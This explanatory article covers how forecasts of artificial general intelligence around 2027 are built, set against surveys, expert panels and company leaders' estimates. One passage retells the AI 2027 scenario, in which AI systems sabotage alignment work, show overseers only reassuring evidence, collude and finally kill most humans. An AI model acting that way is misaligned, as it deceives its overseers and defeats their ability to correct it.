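# How forecasts of artificial general intelligence around 2027 are built, and why they are disputed

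## What is being forecast, and what the AI 2027 scenario says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Published forecasts of when it will arrive, called AI timelines, range from 2027 to the second half of this century, and some people expect that it never will. The best-known forecast of an early arrival, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is written as a story. It follows an invented American company month by month as its AI systems take over first its coding and then its research. By December 2027, the systems are far better than any human at every cognitive task. Numerical forecasts accompany the story.

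### A date is a distribution

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates. A forecaster picks a milestone and divides 100% probability among the years in which it might arrive and, optionally, "never". They often attach a condition, such as no pandemic and no government slowdown. Changing the milestone or the condition shifts the forecast dates, even if the forecaster's view of AI stays the same.

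The single year that ends up in headlines depends on which summary of the distribution someone chose. Here is an invented forecaster:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 12% | 47% |
| 2029 | 8% | 55% |
| 2030 | 7% | 62% |
| 2032 | 8% | 70% |
| 2035 | 10% | 80% |
| 2040 | 10% | 90% |
| 2060 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, meaning the most likely single year, is 2027. The median, the year in which the running total passes 50%, is 2029. The mean, which weights every year by its probability, is 2033. So this person can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also think it 65% likely that 2027 will end without the milestone. The three figures differ because the distribution is lopsided, since the milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. If the last 10% of the probability moved from 2060 to 2100,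 the mean would rise to 2037, while the mode and the median would stay the same. If it moved to "never", there would be no mean, which is a good reason to quote medians. Medians usually come with an 80% interval, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile (here 2026 to 2040).

People who quote a forecast can easily drop its conditions. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that dates the automation of coding, presents its main chart on the assumption of no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious supply chain disruption. It also gives a separate "all-things-considered" date that allows for what its models leave out. Suppose our invented forecaster's 35% by 2027 held only if none of these events occurred, and they thought that 80% likely. Their overall probability would then be 28% (80% of 35%), plus a presumably small contribution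 from the cases where one does occur.

### The milestones

AGI is a poor target for forecasting because people define it differently. AI 2027 instead uses narrower milestones, chosen for the effect each would have on AI research.

The first is the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic's full definition requires that the company be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must also finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers (an invented figure) would need to be able to run 15,000 agents. The definition covers only building and running experiments, not deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the field calls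 research taste.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the next steps. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same 30-by-30 standard for the best human researcher's whole job, including research taste. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the best researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as the best is above the company's median researcher. If the best researcher's labour is worth four times the median's (two doublings), a SIAR's is worth sixteen times the best's (four doublings). Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is ahead by the same doubled gap at every cognitive task, with the gap measured across each whole profession instead of one company's staff.

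AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to these forecasts, changes some of the terms. It forecasts when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A higher level is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Unlike an SC, an AC need not be 30 times as fast as a human, so forecast dates for the two are not interchangeable.

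### Who wrote the scenario, and how

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025 as its first major release. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and written an earlier AI scenario in 2021. His co-author Eli Lifland is a forecaster who, by the team's account, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Another co-author, Thomas Larsen, founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, made the forecasts of computing power and security. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered to rewrite the text to make it more engaging.

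Lifland described how the scenario was written in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that, until the story reached an end. Then they scrapped it and did it again. They say they were not steering towards any particular ending. They finished the bleak ending first, then added the second to also show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start.

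The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The exercises are four-hour war games for 8 to 14 players. They begin in April 2027 of the story, when a superhuman coder has just been built and China already has a copy. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that this is the last moment in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, lists the five supplements that contain the scenario's research: compute, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence), AI goals, and security. Lifland told AXRP that the compute forecast came early and went more or less straight into the text, while the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when shifting the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. He said the takeoff numbers helped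 to space the milestones, but otherwise the two supplements mainly explained reasoning the team already had. The overall date was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the writing began.

He also said that they tried to write what they thought most likely on the big points, then filled in details they knew to be individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI ends up with. Choosing the most likely events every month can make a scenario too uneventful. If each month has a 3% chance of something very strange, the most likely month is always a quiet one, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks they probably made the scenario too quiet.

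### The schedule

AI 2027 measures each stage by an AI R&D progress multiplier, or pace multiplier for short. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The figure includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it measures more than coding speed.

AI 2027 estimates that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI research assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. With a multiplier of *m* on algorithmic progress, overall progress therefore runs at about (*m* + 1)/2 times its normal speed. This gives 2.5 for *m* = 4 and 5.5 for *m* = 10, which the scenario rounds to 2 and 5. The multiplier measures speed relative to human research, so diminishing returns still apply. Suppose that the cost of training a model of GPT-4's class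 halves every year under human research. At a multiplier of 100 it would halve every 3.65 days, but only some five to ten times before the research hit the same diminishing returns that humans would have hit after five to ten years.

The web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* names the invented company OpenBrain, and its American rivals trail it by three to nine months. The last two multipliers below come from the takeoff supplement and the authors' summary.

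| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain has | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Unreliable agents on the market | none given |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, at work inside the company | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, in continuous training | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, the superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies that run most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
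| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5, superintelligent AI researcher | 250 |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 |

The numbers and dates differ slightly between the documents. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5, while the story uses 4. The milestone table puts the superhuman AI researcher in August, but the story introduces Agent-4, which fills that role, in the September chapter.

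The story opens in mid-2025 with assistants that can order a burrito but often get it wrong, while more specialised coding agents start to save programmers hours or even days. The margin notes in the PDF edition by Kokotajlo and colleagues give checkable figures: 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert scores about 70%, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on a network of datacentres equal to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and can train a model with 10<sup>28</sup> operations. (AI 2027 calls that a thousand times GPT-4, but by its own figure of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4 it is five hundred times.) OpenBrain decides to build models that are good above all at AI research, and this decision drives the rest of the story.

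In early 2026, the bet on using AI to speed up AI research begins to produce results. Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it cannot beat a video game it has not played before. In the middle of the year, China's leadership, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, pools its companies' research and starts to concentrate its chips at one enormous site beside a nuclear power plant. In late 2026, a cheaper model called Agent-1-mini comes out, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to this point as substantially better grounded than what follows, because it is largely based on extending straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI that speeds up AI research pushes progress above those trends, which the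 scenario describes as much less predictable.

In January 2027, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at research engineering, and its research taste matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Every human researcher now manages a team of AIs. OpenBrain uses the model only internally. In February, Chinese agents steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by copying about 4% of them from each of some 25 servers in under two hours.

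The scenario's turning point comes in March, when thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to produce two algorithmic advances that lead to Agent-3. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. Research gets only four times faster, because experiments still take time to run, extra coding labour has diminishing returns, and humans must still supply most of the research taste. OpenBrain then has the Agent-3 copies build training environments for the skills they lack, including research taste.

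By June most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully, though removing them all would still slow the work by half. OpenBrain spends 6% of its computing power on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% on their experiments, and it makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. In July it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap remote worker better than the typical OpenBrain employee, and announces that it has achieved AGI. The announcement comes four months after the superhuman coder and five months before superintelligence, so "AGI in 2027" could refer to quite different points in the scenario.

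In August the White House recognizes what is happening, with China two months behind and running at a multiplier of 10 to America's 25. Next comes Agent-4, which runs as some 300,000 copies thinking at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain now makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, limited mainly by a shortage of computing power for experiments. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its training has given it goals its makers did not intend, and it works to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers find circumstantial signs of the misalignment. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been quietly sabotaging them. In October a whistleblower passes the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the model.

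The story splits at this point. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins officials' trust by being extremely useful to them and showing the committee only reassuring evidence. In 2028 the United States and China waive their rules in special zones for robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, broker a peace that actually serves their own interests. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans have become an obstacle to its expansion.

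In the slowdown ending, as the AI Futures Project summarises it, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to a design that reasons in readable text, so that they can catch bad intentions as they form, and they build a superintelligence that is loyal to a small committee of executives and officials. The committee happens to use its power mostly well. China's AI is still misaligned, and the Americans give it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. The slowdown lasts only a few months, and Lifland told AXRP that even with that delay the people in the story could not be confident of success. The team tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving alignment so fast, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

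### What has to happen for it to hold

The forecast date for the superhuman coder relies on a trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR had found that horizons doubled every 7 months between 2019 and 2024 and about every 4 months after that. The forecast assumes that doubling times will keep getting shorter, so that by March 2027 AI completes software tasks that would take a skilled person years, with an 80% success rate. It also assumes that this is enough for a superhuman coder, though the forecasters say they are highly uncertain about what horizon one requires. Their timelines model assigns probabilities to these possibilities. Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo had a simpler underlying intuition, which was that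 AI was already very good at most things other than long chains of action and mainly needed training in those.

The scenario then depends on two research advances in early 2027. The first lets a model pass its internal state back to itself instead of written notes, which could carry more than 1,000 times as much information per step. AI 2027 reports no known case of a leading company using this in its best models at the time of writing, but guesses that the trade-off will look much better by April 2027. The second uses a lot of computation to find good answers with one model, then trains a new model to reach them with less. This already worked for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result, but the scenario requires it to work for vaguer things, such as the quality of a piece of work. The first advance affects the ending more than the date, because AI 2027 grants that models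 which still reasoned in honest English would be easier to catch scheming, and that the story would then be more optimistic.

For the scenario to hold, AI must acquire the research taste of the best human researchers within about five months after March. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the takeoff with no increase in training compute, so every gain between the superhuman coder and superintelligence must then come from better algorithms and data. A shortage of chips for experiments may limit the multiplier to 50 in September, but the multiplier must keep rising.

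Industry has to build a lot before then. The scenario's figures for 2026 include $1 trillion of capital spending on AI worldwide and AI datacentres that draw 38 gigawatts. The United States accounts for 33 of those gigawatts, or 2.5% of its power capacity. OpenBrain alone needs 6 gigawatts and earns $35 billion that year. Much of this has to be financed before the most capable systems go on sale, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research. It also pays people about $4 billion a year to record themselves doing long tasks. The scenario also depends on continued chip shipments from Taiwan. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, during an arms race in which Chinese officials discuss a blockade and an invasion of the island.

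The scenario's political assumptions are mostly that people who could stop AI development don't. The President considers nationalising OpenBrain but only imposes extra security requirements. Rival companies lobby for immediate regulation, but too late. The public dislikes OpenBrain by 60% to 25% and Congress issues subpoenas, but neither slows development. China seeks a treaty without success. OpenBrain's security remains too weak to keep out a determined state, so the theft succeeds, and the resulting narrow lead is repeatedly used as an argument against any pause.

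The scenario depends on some of these assumptions more than others. If the theft had failed, Agent-3 would still have arrived in March, because OpenBrain's research does not depend on the theft, though the pressure on the committee in October would change. But if the horizon trend flattens, there is no superhuman coder in 2027, and the events in the later chapters, which depend on one, cannot follow, whatever governments do.

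### The authors' own dates

When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was the modal year for Kokotajlo and colleagues, and their medians were somewhat later. The title has led many readers to take 2027 as their central estimate, and in November 2025 they added a note to the front page explaining this "to prevent misunderstandings". On the day of release, Alexander had already reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. The other members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

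For the superhuman coder alone, Lifland and Jurkovic published these all-things-considered forecasts in April 2025, with three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch as an outside check:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

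The models behind the three medians made 2027 one of the most likely years, though none of the medians is 2027. The forecasters have since revised their dates more than once.

The speed of events in the later chapters is a separate guess. AI 2027 describes its pace for 2027, from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that outdoes all humans at everything, as roughly its authors' median, and says progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. That year of events could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median date for superintelligence at April 2028, four months later than in the scenario, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

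## The range of published estimates and how each was obtained

Few published dates for AGI come from a model like the one behind AI 2027. Most come from asking a researcher, a panel or a chief executive, and a small change in the question can shift the answer by decades.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading AI venues, up from about 700 respondents and two venues the year before.

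Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, and AI Impacts words the question in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents name the year by which the milestone has a given chance, such as 50%, of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they give the probability that the milestone will be feasible by a year AI Impacts has chosen.

Each respondent gives only three points, so analysts have to build a probability distribution from them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, splits the work into fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and notes that both steps require judgement calls. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 50. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so the analyst has to estimate that from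 a fitted curve. A Weibull curve through her first and last answers puts it about 87 years away, while a lognormal curve through the same answers puts it about 106 years away. Both curves come close to her middle answer.

Combining several people's forecasts also requires a choice of method, which can change the resulting date. Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 95%, 45% and 40% chance of happening by 2040. Their average is 60%, so the averaged curve passes 50% before 2040. But two of the three give it less than a 50% chance by 2040, so the median of the dates when each researcher's probability reaches 50% is after 2040.

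These choices seem to affect the estimates much less than the wording of the question does. AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. It asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. It asked both groups to assume that science would continue undisrupted. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

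Respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI, though on a plain reading it should become feasible no later than HLMI. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat humans at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both definitions are about what machines could do. Perhaps "occupation" makes people picture particular jobs that seem hard to automate, while "every task" stays abstract. Whatever the reason, quoting 2047 as what AI researchers believe leaves out their later answer.

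AI Impacts published its fourth round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. The 50% year was 2042 for HLMI, down from 2061 in the 2016 survey, and 2098 for full automation. The researchers who ran the survey say they cannot clearly explain the 56-year gap between the two. They emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

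A much smaller poll produced much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. But 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both that it needs one and that it already exists or is at most five years away. With 103 people, each percentage could easily be off by several points, and people who answer an online poll about AI may not be typical. The definition alone could also make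 the dates much earlier, because "a wide range" of tasks is a far easier standard to meet than "every task".

### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers they gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

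Under LEAP's definition, an AGI system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, so a system that fell short only in tax law would not qualify.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense will exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

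The 2050 is conditional on that 80%. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall 50% point then falls between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly over those years. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

The question was also about when more than half of LEAP's panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 and then five years of argument about whether it counts should answer 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute had already had trouble with questions of this type. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. In the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that the report had presented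 this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. An expert can expect 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" and still consider rapid progress much more or less likely than that herself. The institute corrected the wording.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, combines its users' predictions and gives more weight to recent ones. Its two main AGI questions use lists of tests instead of a definition. For the easier one, on "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in a standard set of sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The harder one requires a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose the machine, high scores on a broad exam and on programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model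 car from its parts and instructions. A system that did every office job could therefore fail the harder question's tests because it lacked such a robot, which LEAP's definition would not require.

### Company leaders and other individuals

Chief executives usually give their forecasts as brief remarks in interviews. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, and said he was "updating nearer and nearer". Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists the dates as 2028 or 2029.

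The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) calls the history of Hassabis's earlier dates disputed, but his own words make it fairly clear. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying five to ten years at Davos in January 2026 and "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year" at Stanford around the end of May. The near end of his range moved from 2031 to 2028 in nine months, and the far end from 2036 to 2029.

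Hassabis's definition of AGI is among the most demanding in use. In January he said that AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and he added physical skill. In the full interview, published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he leaned towards thinking that one or two more big breakthroughs were needed, in areas such as continual learning and memory. Tom's Guide links his new dates to progress in AI agents, but he has not said which of the missing breakthroughs has been made.

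His colleague Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, has hardly changed his forecast. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* traces his 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 to a 2011 blog post. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. But his date now refers to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories, three to six years later. That would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. Full AGI is close to what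 Hassabis means by AGI, so their forecasts are several years apart even though both name the same year.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an earlier date of 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying at Davos in January 2025 that he expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by then.

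Paul Christiano is a safety researcher who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, founded the Alignment Research Center, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Headlines about his November lectures in Toronto reported a high risk that AI takes control within three years. He did say this, according to the transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), but he had no quantitative model and regarded any number as "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". His forecast is also for an AI takeover rather than for the arrival of AGI. A takeover requires AI that is capable enough, tries to take over and succeeds, so it must be less likely than sufficiently capable AI.

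Christiano came closer to giving a timeline in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow down. He named two recent reasons for changing his mind: how well AI systems were doing on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and new evidence about how much faster Anthropic was progressing.

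Christiano's estimates have changed considerably. In October 2023 he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, though those figures may refer to a somewhat different milestone. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that during autumn 2026 alone he raised his odds of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he called low-confidence.

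Other commentators define AGI more explicitly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His own forecast is a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately gives even odds that it would take AI under ten years to actually do half of those jobs. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026), Patel predicted in November that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of current methods, accepts Hassabis's January definition and expects no system to meet it this decade.

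The table compares these estimates. It also includes the AI Futures Project's return to a 2027 estimate in November 2026 and the view of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought that update went somewhat too far.

| Who | Date stated | Milestone | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | Science undisrupted | 50% by 2042 |
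| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Science undisrupted | 50% by 2098 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | None stated | 2026 or 2027 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | Happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 |
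| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Same | Median 2047 |
| Gary Marcus | Mid-2026 | All human cognitive capabilities | None stated | Not this decade |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 50% by 2034 |
| Shane Legg | September 2026 | Cognitive tasks that most people typically do | None stated | 50% by 2028 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks at a trained human's level | None stated | 66% say it exists or is at most five years away |
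| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | None stated | 2028 or 2029 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | No slowdown | About 1/3 within a year |
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | None stated | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
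| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Matches the best human experts in every field | None stated | By 2030 |

### Where the spread comes from

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Mowshowitz can expect a superhuman AI researcher fairly soon while a LEAP panelist doubts that AI will outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation before 2050, since the first milestone covers only one job.

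Differing definitions explain only part of the 22-year gap between Legg's 2028 and the LEAP experts' 2050. Legg's 2028 is for a much easier milestone, but his date for full AGI would still be roughly 2031 to 2034, at least 16 years before the panel's. Full AGI is also arguably more demanding than LEAP's definition, because it includes great scientific and artistic achievements. The panel's requirement that its own members agree might explain a few of those 16 years. The panel's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and without that assumption the date would be later and the gap larger.

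Assumptions about a slowdown matter more for the near dates. Christiano's one-third chance applies only if developers do not slow down. His overall chance must therefore be lower, and how much lower depends on how likely he thinks a slowdown is.

The effect of wording on forecasts is the best measured, because AI Impacts put its two questions to people from the same pool at the same time. The gaps of 69 and 56 years between the answers are larger than the difference between almost any two individuals' dates in the table. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys. This should reduce confidence in the late dates as well as the early ones, because a researcher whose date can move by half a century when "task" becomes "occupation" probably has no settled date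 in mind.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. AI Impacts' sample probably under-represents the company researchers. The review of forecasting methods identifies a possible bias in the opposite direction, since people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about the field. Superforecasters, whose skill is in forecasting rather than AI, provide a partial check. Their estimate of 2047 is only three years earlier than the experts' estimate of 2050, which suggests that professional enthusiasm does not drive LEAP's result.

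The survey answers are also older than their publication date suggests. Researchers answered AI Impacts' latest survey four months before AI 2027 came out, and the results appeared 21 months after they answered. During those 21 months, Hassabis cut years off his forecast. LEAP gives a reason to doubt that repeating the surveys today would bring them into agreement with the company leaders. Its panel rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 twice, about nine months apart, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of all participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The panelists may have changed their minds too little. In the same round, the experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and before the round closed METR had already published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes.

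### Do company leaders exaggerate?

Company leaders have a motive to name early dates. They need investors to pay for datacentres years before the most valuable products exist, and they compete for researchers who want to work on something historic. A claim that AGI is three years away helps with both, and does the speaker little harm if it is wrong, because by then the speaker can give a new date or choose an easier definition. Hassabis himself has complained about this. When Kantrowitz told him that Sam Altman of OpenAI would like people to agree that AGI had already arrived, he replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term". Hassabis has motives too, and according to Tom's Guide he acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

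One reply is that commercial interests don't explain the forecasts very well. If leaders simply said whatever helped their companies most, Hassabis and Legg should have welcomed the idea that AGI is already here, but both rejected it. Legg's date goes back to his 2011 blog post, so the fundraising needs of 2026 can't explain it, though he had already co-founded DeepMind by then and was not disinterested. People who do not sell AI, such as Patel and Mowshowitz, also give early dates.

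Other parties to the dispute also have motives. Infobae cites Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. A well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect, as does an academic whose research programme would lose its purpose if current methods were enough to reach AGI.

The people with the strongest motives also have the best information. Company researchers use unreleased models every day and see internal measurements that outsiders don't. Their shorter timelines could come from this evidence, from their shares in the company, or from working among people who believe the same thing. Comparing their dates with those of academics cannot separate these explanations, because the two groups differ in all three respects. A forecast from an outsider with access to the internal data and no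 stake in the company would be a better test. According to Infobae, Christiano complained in his second lecture that companies hold the key information. Three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and reached a conclusion similar to his about acceleration, but could not publish the underlying results.

A speaker's interest in the outcome is therefore a good reason to ask how they arrived at a date, not to dismiss it. The executives' forecasts are harder to check than the surveys. AI Impacts publishes its questions and anonymised answers, so Adamczewski or anyone else can redo the calculation and get a different curve. Hassabis gave no probability with his "two to three years", so even if 2029 ends without AGI, nobody will be able to measure how wrong he was.

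## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Hassabis gave no calculation for his "two to three years". Forecasters who want a date that others can recompute usually start from METR's time horizons, which AI 2027 used to forecast its superhuman coder. The calculation needs the current horizon, its doubling time and the horizon that AI would need to reach the milestone. METR measures the first two, but forecasters have to guess the third.

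### How METR measures a horizon

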